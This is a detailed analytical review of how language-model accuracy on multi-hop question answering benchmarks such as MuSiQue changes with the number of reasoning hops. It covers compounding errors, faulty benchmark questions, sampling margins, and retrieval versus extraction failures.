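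The table below compares results from four tests. MuseD is a set of deduction problems from *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024), which scores the steps as well as the answers. ProLong is the Prolog test.

| Test | What it measures | Short proofs | Long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, trained T5 model | Right answers | 99.1% at depth 1 | 99.3% at depth 5 |
| ProofWriter, trained T5 model | Right proofs | 98.7% at depth 1 | 86.4% at depth 5 |
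| MuseD, GPT-4o | Step score | 93 at 1 step | 64 at 10 steps |
| MuseD, o1-preview | Step score | 93 at 1 step | 70 at 10 steps |
| ProLong, four open models | Right answers | 99.1% at depth 2 | 69.8% at depth 10 |
| Juran and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Right answers | 100% at 1–3 steps | 100% at 13–20 steps |
| Juran and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B | Right answers | 100% at 1–3 steps | 95% at 13–20 steps |
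| Juran and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Right answers | 89% at 1–3 steps | 10% at 13–20 steps |

In ProofWriter, the model's answers were as accurate at depth five as at depth one, but its proofs got worse. If each step had the same independent risk of error, a success rate of 98.7% per step would give 93.7% correct proofs at five steps, but the actual figure was 86.4%. The scoring is strict, since a proof has to match a reference proof exactly. The steady answer accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because Juran and colleagues report that ProofWriter's labels follow a surface cue.

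Beyond depth 10, most of the eight models tested on ProLong scored near chance (50%). GPT-5.5 did best and still reached 67% at depth 20. The models increasingly answered that a statement was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements but identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

ProLong measures depth by the longest branch of a proof, and each rule can open several branches. Since a provable statement needs every rule and fact in its program, a proof of depth 10 has far more than ten steps. This helps reconcile ProLong's results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score on up to 20 mandatory steps. ProLong's programs also get longer with depth, from a median of 133 tokens to 62,000. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the length at about 2,600 tokens, the four open models' scores still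 fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, so both length and depth mattered.

These tests don't give a single rate of decline to compare with MuSiQue's, but MuSiQue's two to four hops correspond to their easy end. The four open models averaged 99% on ProLong at depth 2 and 98% at depth 4. Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on problems with up to seven mandatory steps, though gpt-oss-120b dropped from 89% at one to three steps to 40% at four to seven. If a model that handles seven explicit steps loses many points between two and four hops on MuSiQue, the extra deduction is unlikely to be the main reason.

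## How much does accuracy fall from two hops to three and four?

On MuSiQue, systems that work through a question in steps typically lose 15 to 30 F1 points between two hops and four. Trivedi and colleagues reported the first such drop, for a two-part system. One part, trained on MuSiQue's own decompositions, split each question into sub-questions, and the other answered them in order, putting each answer into the next sub-question. The system scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. Its overall F1 rose 9.4 points, from 49.8, when it was given the correct sub-questions, so some of its errors came from the splitting.

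The Longformer that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. It was 16 points behind the step-by-step system at two hops but 14 points ahead at four.

### Why a flat line can be a bad sign

To score 42 at every length by taking every step, a system would have to get each hop right 65% of the time on two-hop questions, 75% on three-hop questions and 81% on four-hop questions. There is no obvious reason why the steps of longer questions should be that much easier. A system that skips to the last hop could score the same at every length without getting better at each hop, so the Longformer's steady scores are more likely to come from skipping steps than from handling longer chains of reasoning.

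Models can also score high while skipping steps. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan et al., 2026) gave 790 MuSiQue questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, which answered 86% to 89% correctly. It then removed one gold paragraph at a time from the questions each model had answered correctly. On average, the models still answered correctly after 73% of these removals. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference.

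Memory probably explains part of this. Tao and colleagues rewrote the needed facts in 73 of the questions with invented names, and the share of removals that led to a wrong answer rose from 23% to 58%. It reached 91% when they also added complete false chains. The models still scored 69% to 84% on the full set of 790 rewritten questions, so they can evidently follow the intended steps when the text allows no shortcut.

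The main MuSiQue scores combine all chain lengths. If the 790 questions have the same mix of lengths as the development set, a constant success rate of 95% per hop would give an average accuracy of 87%, with about 90% at two hops, 86% at three and 81% at four. At this level of accuracy, even a system that reasoned through every hop would show only a modest decline from two hops to four.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two, three and four hops

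No one seems to have published MuSiQue scores by number of hops for the strongest models of late 2026. The fullest recent results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Liu's *Track, Rank, Crack* (July 2026), which used all of HotpotQA's development questions and all of MuSiQue's answerable ones.

The model did not see a question's paragraphs all at once. It had a tool that searched them and returned the three best matches, one that fetched a paragraph by its title, and one that submitted an answer. It could take up to 20 turns. Liu compared several ways of prompting the model to use these tools:

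- ReAct alternates between writing a thought and using a tool.
- ReAct-CoT adds a fuller chain of thought before each action.
- Self-Ask splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in order.
- IRCoT alternates between reasoning and retrieval.
- Reflexion reviews its first attempt and makes a second.
- Notes is ReAct with a free-form notepad.
- SLEUTH, Liu's own method, keeps structured notes.

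| Method (F1) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue, 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.9 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 50.3 |
| ReAct-CoT | 75.1 | 68.9 | 66.0 | 51.2 |
| Self-Ask | 76.0 | 67.7 | 63.6 | 47.4 |
| IRCoT | 74.1 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 48.3 |
| Reflexion | 77.8 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 50.4 |
| Notes | 75.2 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 50.8 |
| SLEUTH | 80.6 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 62.2 |

Every method's accuracy fell by less than 5 points between two and three hops, then by 11 to 17 points between three and four. ReAct's accuracy was 6.7 points lower on MuSiQue's two-hop questions than on HotpotQA, a larger drop than between two and three hops.

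Part of the drop at four hops comes from the limit on turns. ReAct ran out of turns on 2.8% of two-hop questions, 3.8% of three-hop questions and 17.8% of four-hop questions. Its exact match was 54.6, 52.0 and 42.0 over all questions, and 56.2, 54.0 and 51.1 over those it answered within the limit. Excluding the unanswered questions seems to reduce the decline between two and four hops from almost 13 points to 5.

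However, the questions that used up all the turns were probably harder than the rest. When Liu told ReAct at turn 14 to stop searching and answer, its exact match score on four-hop questions rose by only 0.2 points. Raising the limit from 10 turns to 15 had increased that score from 34.1 to 40.7, but raising it again to 20 added 1.3 points. More turns would therefore have recovered few of the missing answers.

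Exact match also understates ReAct's decline, because more of its responses at two hops (13.3%) than at four (4.4%) contained the right answer with extra words around it. If these responses count as correct, ReAct's accuracy was 67.9% at two hops, 63.1% at three and 46.4% at four, a fall of more than 21 points.

### What structured notes changed

SLEUTH makes the model write three lists on every turn: facts it has confirmed, with their sources; possible answers, ranked by the evidence for them; and open questions, ranked by priority. The top open question determines the next search. If the model has at least two confirmed facts by turn 14, SLEUTH instructs it to answer from what it has.

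Liu concludes that SLEUTH's advantage over the best established method on each set of questions grows with difficulty, from about 5 points of exact match on HotpotQA to 11 on four-hop questions. Within MuSiQue, SLEUTH's lead over ReAct in exact match is about the same at two, three and four hops (11.9, 11.7 and 11.1 points), but its lead in F1 grows from 6.6 to 8.0 to 11.9. The difference seems to arise because SLEUTH must copy its answers word for word from its confirmed facts. This rule reduced wordy answers at two hops, where ReAct had many, but not at four. F1 is less sensitive to extra words, so the growing F1 lead is better evidence that SLEUTH's notes help more on longer chains.

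Much of SLEUTH's performance came from the list of facts. A version with only that list scored 58.8 F1 at four hops, and adding either of the other lists alone did not improve the score. The instruction to answer also helped, raising exact match from 49.1 to 53.1. Without it, SLEUTH ran out of turns on 24.7% of four-hop questions, and in 92% of those runs the right answer was already in the text it had collected.

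GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, showed a similar decline. With ReAct, its exact match was 55.4 at two hops, 49.7 at three and 37.8 at four. With SLEUTH, it was 61.5, 54.3 and 48.9. In its first SLEUTH runs, GLM-5 kept the required notes on only about 15% of turns and scored 29.9 at four hops. Clearer instructions and a program that rejected responses without proper notes raised the share of turns with notes to about 99% and the four-hop score by 19 points, to 48.9. The same model can therefore score very differently on the same four-hop questions, depending on how the system organises the work.

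### Two more sets of scores

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, with a search system on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The model's response contained the reference answer for 57.7% of two-hop questions, 44.0% of three-hop questions and 31.9% of four-hop questions. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures were 56.8%, 50.6% and 28.9%. Accuracy falls almost evenly by the first measure, but much faster after three hops by the second.

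Scores like these also depend on whether the search retrieves the needed facts. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that the retrieved passages lacked the needed fact for about half of the 6,404 hops in the MuSiQue development set.

Yun and colleagues tested models on CRiT-QA, the version of MuSiQue with invented facts and false chains. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 52.8 at two hops to 47.9 at three and 36.5 at four. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell from 52.8 at two hops to 36.1 at four. Each hop in CRiT-QA comes with its own false chain, so four-hop questions have more misleading paragraphs as well as more steps.

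### Collapse or steady compounding?

In the simple model of Trivedi and colleagues, a system with success rate p on each hop scores at most p^k at k hops. If it reaches that limit, the k-th root of its score S gives the implied rate per hop:

$$\hat p_k=S_k^{1/k}$$

ReAct's 50.3 F1 at four hops gives a per-hop rate of 0.503^(1/4) ≈ 0.84. This rate should be the same at every length if errors compound steadily. If systems collapse beyond three hops, it should drop sharply at four.

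| System | Measure | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Implied rate per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step system of Trivedi and colleagues | F1 | 57.9 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 0.76, 0.78, 0.73 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | F1 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 50.3 | 0.84, 0.87, 0.84 |
| SLEUTH, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | F1 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 62.2 | 0.88, 0.90, 0.89 |
| ReAct, GLM-5 | Exact match | 55.4 | 49.7 | 37.8 | 0.74, 0.79, 0.78 |
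| GPT-4o-mini with search | Contains the answer | 57.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.75 |
| GPT-4o on CRiT-QA | F1 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 36.5 | 0.73, 0.78, 0.78 |

The per-hop success rates are much steadier than the scores. If the per-hop rate stayed constant, the four-hop score would be the square of the two-hop score. For ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two-hop score of 70.2 gives an expected four-hop score of about 49, and the actual score was 50.3. Only the 2022 system falls clearly short, with 28.1 against an expected 34.

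ReAct's score appears to fall sharply at four hops, dropping 15 points after a drop of only 5 from two hops to three. But at an accuracy of 0.84 per hop, its three-hop score should have been about 59, and it was 65.6. By this estimate, the three-hop questions were easier than expected, and the four-hop questions were about as hard as expected. An estimate based on the three-hop score instead predicts 57 at four hops, 7 points above the actual score.

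The data don't show which interpretation is right, because the questions at each length are different. MuSiQue's two-hop questions are not simply the first halves of its four-hop questions. Chance alone could also move a four-hop score by about five points, since there are 405 four-hop questions.

The calculation also treats F1 as a probability, although F1 is an average of partial credit. For ReAct, the share of responses that contained the right answer is closer to a probability, and using it instead gives much the same result, with rates of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.83.

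A more serious problem is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a system gets each hop right 99% of the time on half of the questions and 70% of the time on the other half. It would score 73.5% at two hops and 60.0% at four, so the per-hop rate implied by these scores would rise from 0.86 to 0.88 even though no hop became easier. A flat implied rate could therefore hide some decline in per-hop accuracy with depth. Shortcuts have the same effect, as with the Longformer, whose implied rate rises from 0.65 to 0.81.

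The steps are also not independent. In *Omanic*, when models answered every sub-question correctly, they still got only about 60% of the full four-hop questions right without writing out their steps. Multiplying their success rates on the sub-questions would have predicted 100%. The implied rate therefore includes the difficulty of joining steps and doesn't measure single-hop accuracy alone.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) varied the positions of the gold paragraphs, which contain the facts needed for the answer, in the context of three- and four-hop MuSiQue questions. When some were in a favourable position and others in a poor one, accuracy was close to that for the poor position alone. One badly placed fact can therefore affect accuracy more than the average difficulty of the steps does.

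On balance, MuSiQue's scores fit errors compounding steadily with each hop better than a general collapse in accuracy after three hops. MuSiQue tests no questions longer than four hops, so this conclusion can't be extended far beyond three.

### One to four hops in a novel

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of hops matters when the text is far longer than twenty paragraphs. It used 83 out-of-copyright novels. GPT-4o first wrote a question and answer from one paragraph. A program then added another paragraph that shared a keyword with it, and GPT-4o rewrote the question to use both. These two steps were repeated until the question used up to four paragraphs. Before filtering, the benchmark has 1,000 questions for each number of paragraphs, from one to four.

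Seven models, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered with a chain of thought, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows the models' average accuracy as a percentage.

| Text supplied | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed paragraphs | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens of the novel | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
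| 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |
| Seven retrieved passages | 54.7 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.8 |

Between one hop and four, accuracy fell by one point with only the needed paragraphs and by about 12 points with the long excerpts. Most of the decline therefore came from having to find the paragraphs in a long text. Retrieving seven short passages made the results worse, because a search could miss one of the needed paragraphs.

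Accuracy also declines differently than on MuSiQue. It falls most between one hop and two, then drops only 5 or 6 points over the next two hops combined in the long excerpts. At 128,000 tokens, the implied success rate per hop rises from 0.82 at one hop to 0.91 at four. As with the Longformer, a rising rate suggests that the models did not need to complete every step in order.

The wording of the questions helps explain this. In one example, a character finds a map, then a statue, then a key, and uses the key to open a pedestal. The four-hop question asks how she opened it "using the map, the statue clues, and the retrieved key". This wording gives away what the earlier steps were supposed to discover, so a reader can look for the pedestal without first finding the key. Human validators judged that about 95% of the questions required exactly the stated number of steps, but a question can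 need four pieces of text without each piece being necessary to find the next.

The filtering also seems inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues say they discarded every question that any model missed when given only the needed paragraphs, but they removed only 42 of the 1,000 four-hop questions, although by their figures the weakest model missed about 104. Some faulty questions may therefore remain.

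### Beyond four hops

Some newer tests go beyond MuSiQue's four hops. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies, including GPT-5.6-sol, Fable 5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and could use software tools to search and read the documents. Sánchez assigned each question a length of two to five linked look-ups, but did not establish that a model had to make all of them.

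When the collection contained only the relevant documents, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly. Average accuracy across the models was about 93% at three hops, 84% at four and 66% at five. With irrelevant documents added, average accuracy was 97% at two hops, 80% at three, 70% at four and 57% at five.

With only the relevant documents, the implied success rate per hop falls from 1.00 at two hops to 0.92 at five, so accuracy falls faster than it would if the rate stayed constant. But only seven questions have five hops, so one answer changes accuracy at that length by 14 points. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective and that some conclusions depended on the automatic grader. The faster decline is therefore plausible but not established.

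The evidence that accuracy collapses is clearer when models answer without writing out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of one to six facts in the database Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" In one version, the prompt stated all the facts but replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models could not answer from memory. The prompt also included sixteen decoy chains that used the same kinds of relation.

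The three models compared, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Kimi's accuracy then fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. Its implied success rate per hop fell from almost 1.00 at three hops to 0.81 at six. If that rate had stayed the same, Kimi would have scored 98% at six hops. DeepSeek did no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six.

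*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) offers a theory that would predict such a pattern. In this theory, a model that answers in a single pass can handle only a limited amount of information. More hops and longer texts increase the amount it has to handle. If that amount grows faster than the number of hops, it eventually exceeds the model's capacity, and accuracy drops abruptly.

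The number of steps at which accuracy falls depends on the task. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of connections in a random network and asked them to name a point exactly *k* steps from a starting point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named an immediate neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a single chain because a model has to consider several routes and rule out points it could reach in fewer steps.

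Kimi was almost perfect at three hops but failed most questions at six, so the scores of Liu's agents at two to four hops are a poor basis for predicting their accuracy on longer chains. They wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way as Kimi at five or six hops, because they wrote down their findings between searches.

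## Is it the number of hops that makes a question hard?

MuSiQue's questions with more hops also have more words, branch more often and make up less of the training set. Some of the decline in accuracy from two hops to four could come from these differences, from faulty questions or from chance. The table combines question and answer lengths from Liu with counts from Trivedi et al. and Bänziger et al.

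| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average question length (tokens) | 13.9 | 20.9 | 25.8 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Gold paragraphs among the twenty | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of training questions | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Development questions that branch | 0% | 25% | 39% |

### What else changes with the number of hops

MuSiQue's questions contain about seven tokens per hop regardless of the number of hops, so average scores can't separate the effect of more hops from that of longer wording. Length alone probably explains little, though. HotpotQA's questions average 15.7 tokens, slightly more than MuSiQue's two-hop questions, yet Liu's ReAct agent scored almost 7 F1 points higher on HotpotQA.

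The sub-questions may also differ between short and long chains. Trivedi and colleagues limited the combined length of the sub-questions, which probably favoured short ones in longer chains. Many of the shortest come from databases of facts. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* counts 2,304 of the 6,404 sub-questions in the development set as mere shorthand, such as "Green ≫ performer" for "Who is the performer of Green?" Trivedi and colleagues kept the mix of sources similar across the training, development and test sets, but they don't describe doing the same across chain lengths.

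A question's wording carries some information about how many hops it needs. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) trained a small language model to predict the number of hops from the question alone, and it was right for 77.8% of MuSiQue questions. However, the test questions seem to have come from MuSiQue's training set, where always answering "two" would be right 72% of the time.

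MuSiQue favours longer questions in one respect, which is that they come with fewer distractors. Every context has twenty paragraphs, so a two-hop question has eighteen distractors and a four-hop question has sixteen. To test the effect of distractors, Iratni and colleagues gave a model all the gold paragraphs and then added one distractor. Its score fell by more than 26% on two-hop questions, 13.5% on three-hop questions and 14.4% on four-hop questions. The distractor made up a third of the two-hop context and a fifth of the four-hop context, which may explain much of the difference.

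A system that always retrieves five passages, like the baseline that Iratni and colleagues used, has the opposite bias. It can retrieve three irrelevant passages and still have everything it needs for a two-hop question, but it can retrieve only one irrelevant passage for a four-hop question.

The shortage of four-hop training questions matters only for systems trained on MuSiQue. It could help explain why the step-by-step system of Trivedi and colleagues did worse at four hops than it would have if errors had compounded steadily with each hop, since the component that split questions was trained on only 1,175 four-hop examples. Liu's agents relied on prompting alone, so the shortage can't explain their decline.

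Those agents did process more text. ReAct averaged 3 turns and about 6,000 tokens on a HotpotQA question, but 10 turns and about 51,000 tokens on a four-hop MuSiQue question. The Prolog tests showed that long texts lower accuracy even when the reasoning is simple. Depth also affected accuracy in those tests when programs were about equal in length. In the test built from novels, most of the decline disappeared when models received only the paragraphs they needed.

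No published comparison on MuSiQue seems to hold wording, sources, shape and the amount of text constant at once.

### Faulty questions

Faulty questions can also make longer chains look harder, because small error rates add up when questions are joined. If 3% of the links between facts are wrong, about 94% of two-hop questions are sound but 89% of four-hop ones are, and a perfect system would score almost six points lower on the four-hop questions.

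Audits of HotpotQA have found many more problems than that. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 of its questions to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 66 as badly written and corrected the answers to six more. Many of the 66 were probably just too open-ended, because the researchers also rejected questions with too many acceptable answers to list.

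They estimate that the benchmark itself caused 91% of the errors that models made on the original questions. On the 184 questions they kept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors and the weakest model made ten. These counts are low partly because the researchers added models' valid answers to the list of accepted ones. For example, they accepted "Salma Hayek" where HotpotQA's answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault".

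As a system improves, faulty reference answers account for a larger share of its errors. *CRITIC* (2023), which presents a method for correcting a model's answers with tools such as search, includes a manual analysis of failures on HotpotQA. With chain of thought alone, ambiguous reference answers caused 20% of the failures and wrong ones caused 9%. With the correction method, ambiguous reference answers caused 37%, wrong ones 10% and outdated ones 2%.

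For MuSiQue, the best evidence is a small audit by Tao and colleagues. From a sample of 80 questions, they checked by hand those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and found seven faulty. One asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. Another asks when three carmakers opened American plants, and the only accepted answer is "1981", while models answered "early 1980s". A four-hop question about a people expelled from "the natural boundary between Thailand and Vat Yotkeo's country" made no sense as a single question. The sample may contain other faulty questions that more than two models answered as expected.

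Three current models averaged about 95% on the remaining 73 questions. If they missed all seven faulty ones, their average on the full sample would be about 87%, the same as on the larger set of 790 questions that Tao and colleagues used. The faulty questions would then account for about two thirds of their errors on the sample.

Judging by their wording, four of the seven faulty questions have two hops, two have three and one has four. That is 8% or 9% of the sample at each length, so there is no sign that faults become more common in longer questions, though seven cases are weak evidence. A plausible reason is that in five of the seven, the problem is with the final answer, and every question has just one final answer however many hops it has. Only faults in the earlier links, or in how the links are joined, should become more common as chains grow.

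If each of the seven faults came from one bad link, 3.3% of the 209 links in the 80 questions would be bad. At that rate, ReAct's F1 would fall from 70.2 at two hops to about 66 at four, but it actually fell to 50.3. Bad links could explain the entire decline only if they made up about 15% of all links.

A higher estimate comes from *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap*, which used a language model to judge whether retrieved passages were enough to answer each sub-question. When the passages included the gold paragraph, the model still judged them insufficient for 18.3% of hops, which the paper describes as ambiguous. If all of these were faults, only about 45% of four-hop questions would be sound. The judge was probably too strict, because at 18.3% per hop, about 40% of the 73 questions that Tao and colleagues kept would be unsound, yet current models' answers matched the benchmark's on 95%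 of them.

Human scores at each chain length would help answer this question. If long and short questions are equally sound and the extra steps are easy for people, careful readers should do about as well on both. No one seems to have published such scores. Trivedi and colleagues report one human score for all lengths combined, based on 125 questions. If these had the same mix of lengths as the development and test sets, only about 21 had four hops.

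### How far chance can move a score

For a score *s*, the share of *n* questions answered correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 405 four-hop questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is 4.9 points. Many studies use only part of the development set, which makes the margin much wider. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of how to train models to use search tools, uses 500 questions and reports that roughly 55% are two-hop, 30% three-hop and 15% four-hop. The table gives the number of questions for each number of hops, with the margin for a score of 50% in brackets.

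| Questions used | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full development set | 1,252 (±2.8) | 760 (±3.6) | 405 (±4.9) |
| *Knowing When to Ask*, approximate | 275 (±5.9) | 150 (±8.0) | 75 (±11.3) |
| Human test, estimated | 65 (±12.2) | 39 (±15.7) | 21 (±21.4) |
| Tao and colleagues, after the audit | 39 (±15.7) | 23 (±20.4) | 11 (±29.5) |

Chance can't plausibly explain a 20-point drop in accuracy between two hops and four on the full development set. It is much harder to tell whether errors compound steadily or accuracy collapses, because testing for steady compounding means predicting the four-hop score from the two-hop score, and both scores are uncertain. For a system that scores 70% at two hops and 50% at four, the difference between the predicted and actual four-hop scores has a margin of error of about 6 points on the full set and about 14 points with 500 questions. A study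 with 500 questions could therefore miss a substantial collapse or report one that isn't there.

Comparing two systems is more reliable when both answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Liu estimated that SLEUTH led ReAct by 11.1 points in exact match at four hops, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 15.3. If each system had answered a different set of 405 questions, the interval would have been about 14 points wide instead of 8.

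All these margins are probably somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if MuSiQue's questions were independent, when many share a sub-question or a bridge entity. A system that can't answer "Who was the first President of Namibia?" may fail every question that includes it.

Small samples also limit what researchers can learn from reading wrong answers. *Knowing When to Ask* analyzes 100 wrong answers, 20 of them to four-hop questions. Reclassifying one of those 20 changes a category's share of four-hop errors by five percentage points.

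### Three hops in one study may not be three in another

In MuSiQue, a hop is a sub-question with its own gold paragraph. In the test built from novels, a hop is a paragraph, and in *ImplicitHop* it is a fact from a database. Other studies define hops in ways that are harder to compare.

Tao and colleagues count a hop as a piece of evidence they can remove. When they rewrote MuSiQue's questions, they split some hops into two statements that a reader has to combine. For example, one statement is that a manuscript has entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and the other is that the museum named under E7 displays it. Finding the museum now takes two facts, but they still count it as one hop. Their method splits at least half of the hops in each question, so a "four-hop" question requires at least six facts.

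Several hops can also rely on the same text. Tao and colleagues rewrote questions from FRAMES, another benchmark, which links each question to Wikipedia articles but doesn't mark the hops. A language model worked out the chain of hops for each question, and several hops could come from the same article. Iratni and colleagues, by contrast, use the number of hops to decide how many passages to retrieve, which makes sense only if each hop has its own passage.

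Researchers don't always agree on the number of hops, even for the same benchmark. Liu lists all of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions as two-hop, while Trivedi and colleagues say it has both two-hop and four-hop questions. A chart that combined results from different benchmarks by number of hops could therefore show or hide a decline in performance just because researchers counted hops differently.

### What a clean test would hold constant

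The best way to isolate the effect of depth would be to lengthen the same question one hop at a time. MuSiQue's question about Billy Giles shows how this could work:

- One hop: "What currency is used in Northern Ireland?"
- Two hops: "What currency is used in the part of the UK where Belfast is?"
- Three hops: "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"

All three versions of the question have the same answer and the same final step, and a system could receive the same twenty paragraphs for each. The three-hop version is shorter than the two-hop one, so a longer chain doesn't require a longer question. MuSiQue has no sets of questions like this, but researchers could write them from its decompositions.

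Researchers would have to invent the names, since most models can name Northern Ireland's currency from their training data. They would also need to check that every hop is necessary. The 790 questions that Tao and colleagues rewrote come close to this standard. Removing the evidence for one hop made models fail 94% of the time on questions they had previously answered correctly. People should also answer questions with each number of hops, so that researchers don't mistake faulty links for difficult reasoning.

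A test of whether more hops make a question harder should use chains of the same shape, and any system that needs training should be trained on equal numbers of questions of each length. Search agents would need enough turns to finish the longest chains. For a margin of error of two percentage points at a score of 50%, the test would need about 2,400 questions at each length, six times the number of four-hop questions in MuSiQue's development set. Using the same underlying questions at every length would reduce the number needed to measure a decline in scores as chains get longer.

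## Which step fails in a long chain, and what repairs it?

A wrong answer to a four-hop question doesn't show which step failed. The system may not have found one of the texts it needed, or it may have had every text and misread them or connected them incorrectly. These failures need different repairs, and a repair that raises overall scores may leave the gap between short and long chains unchanged.

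### Later texts are harder to find

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* checks every hop of MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions separately. At each hop, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a sub-question, and a keyword search returned the three best matches, which were added to the passages from earlier hops. The same model then judged whether the passages collected so far were enough to answer the sub-question. On 200 examples, the model agreed with human annotators 92% of the time and was stricter than they were in 12 of the 16 disagreements.

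| Hop | Sub-questions | Answerable from the passages so far | Expected if misses carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,417 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Second | 2,417 | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Third | 1,165 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Fourth | 405 | 18.5% | 22.0% |

The last column shows the success rates expected if each search succeeded 68.5% of the time after all the earlier ones had succeeded, and always failed otherwise. The actual figures are only slightly lower, so the fourth search need not be much harder in itself. A system that doesn't learn where Billy Giles died doesn't know which place to look up next, so its later searches fail too. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first row covers questions of all lengths and the last row covers only those with four hops.

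A missing fact doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The researchers also trained a small classifier to imitate the judge and flag hops whose fact was missing. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the classifier flagged no hops, 44.9% when it flagged two and 8.5% when it flagged four. When two facts seemed to be missing, GPT-4.1-mini must often have filled the gaps from memory or by guessing. The system also got almost a third of the questions wrong when no facts seemed to be missing.

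A single search with the whole question runs into the same difficulty. In *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, Bacellar (2026) searched 11,654 passages for each of 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The top five results included 77.9% of the gold paragraphs for two-hop questions, 68.9% for three-hop questions and 46.2% for four-hop questions. The search found at least one gold paragraph for 98.5% of questions, but found all of them for only 37.6%. To succeed fully on a four-hop question, four of the top five results must be gold paragraphs, and the question names few of the people and places that the later paragraphs are about.

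### Missing passages or missing facts?

The fact-grounding study divides the failed hops into retrieval failures, where the search hasn't found the gold paragraph, and extraction failures, where it has but the needed fact does not seem to be there. In the paper's main count, there are 1,962 retrieval failures (30.7% of hops) and 1,749 extraction failures (27.3%). The paper concludes that even a perfect search tool would leave nearly half of the problem unsolved.

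Elsewhere, the same paper puts the extraction failure rate at about 9% at every depth and attributes the decline from the first hop to the fourth entirely to retrieval. The two figures appear to be based on different rules for when a gold paragraph counts as found. For the lower figure (598 extraction failures in 6,404 hops), the search at that hop must have returned the paragraph. For the higher one, the paragraph can be anywhere among the accumulated passages.

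The looser rule adds about 1,160 hops, and the counts imply that the judge found the fact in only about 13 of them, or 1%. When the search at that hop had returned the gold paragraph, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. The judge probably never read the gold paragraphs for the added hops, perhaps because the system fetched them only later, since turning up at a different hop is unlikely to make a paragraph so much less informative. The stricter rule's 9% figure therefore seems safer. Under that rule, extraction failures make up about 18% of the hops that the judge called unanswerable, compared with nearly half under the looser rule.

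Retrieval accounts for most of the decline, but a fourth-hop paragraph also seems less likely to answer its sub-question once the system has it, so the constant 9% doesn't quite show that depth affects only retrieval. At the fourth hop, the passages were sufficient 18.5% of the time, which means the search returned the gold paragraph in at most about 28% of cases. In at least a third of those cases, the judge could not find the fact. The same calculation for the first hop gives about one in eight.

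The extraction failures mostly persisted when the researchers replaced keyword search with Contriever, which compares passages by meaning. Where both tools found the gold paragraph, 77% of the extraction failures with keyword search also occurred with Contriever. Some of these are probably due to faults in MuSiQue's questions, and others may reflect the judge's strictness.

### Searching again

If the passages are missing, an obvious repair is to search again. The researchers tried two methods. In the first, the system rephrased the sub-question and added three more passages. In the second, it retrieved twenty candidates and kept the best three according to a reranker, a model that scores how well each passage fits a query.

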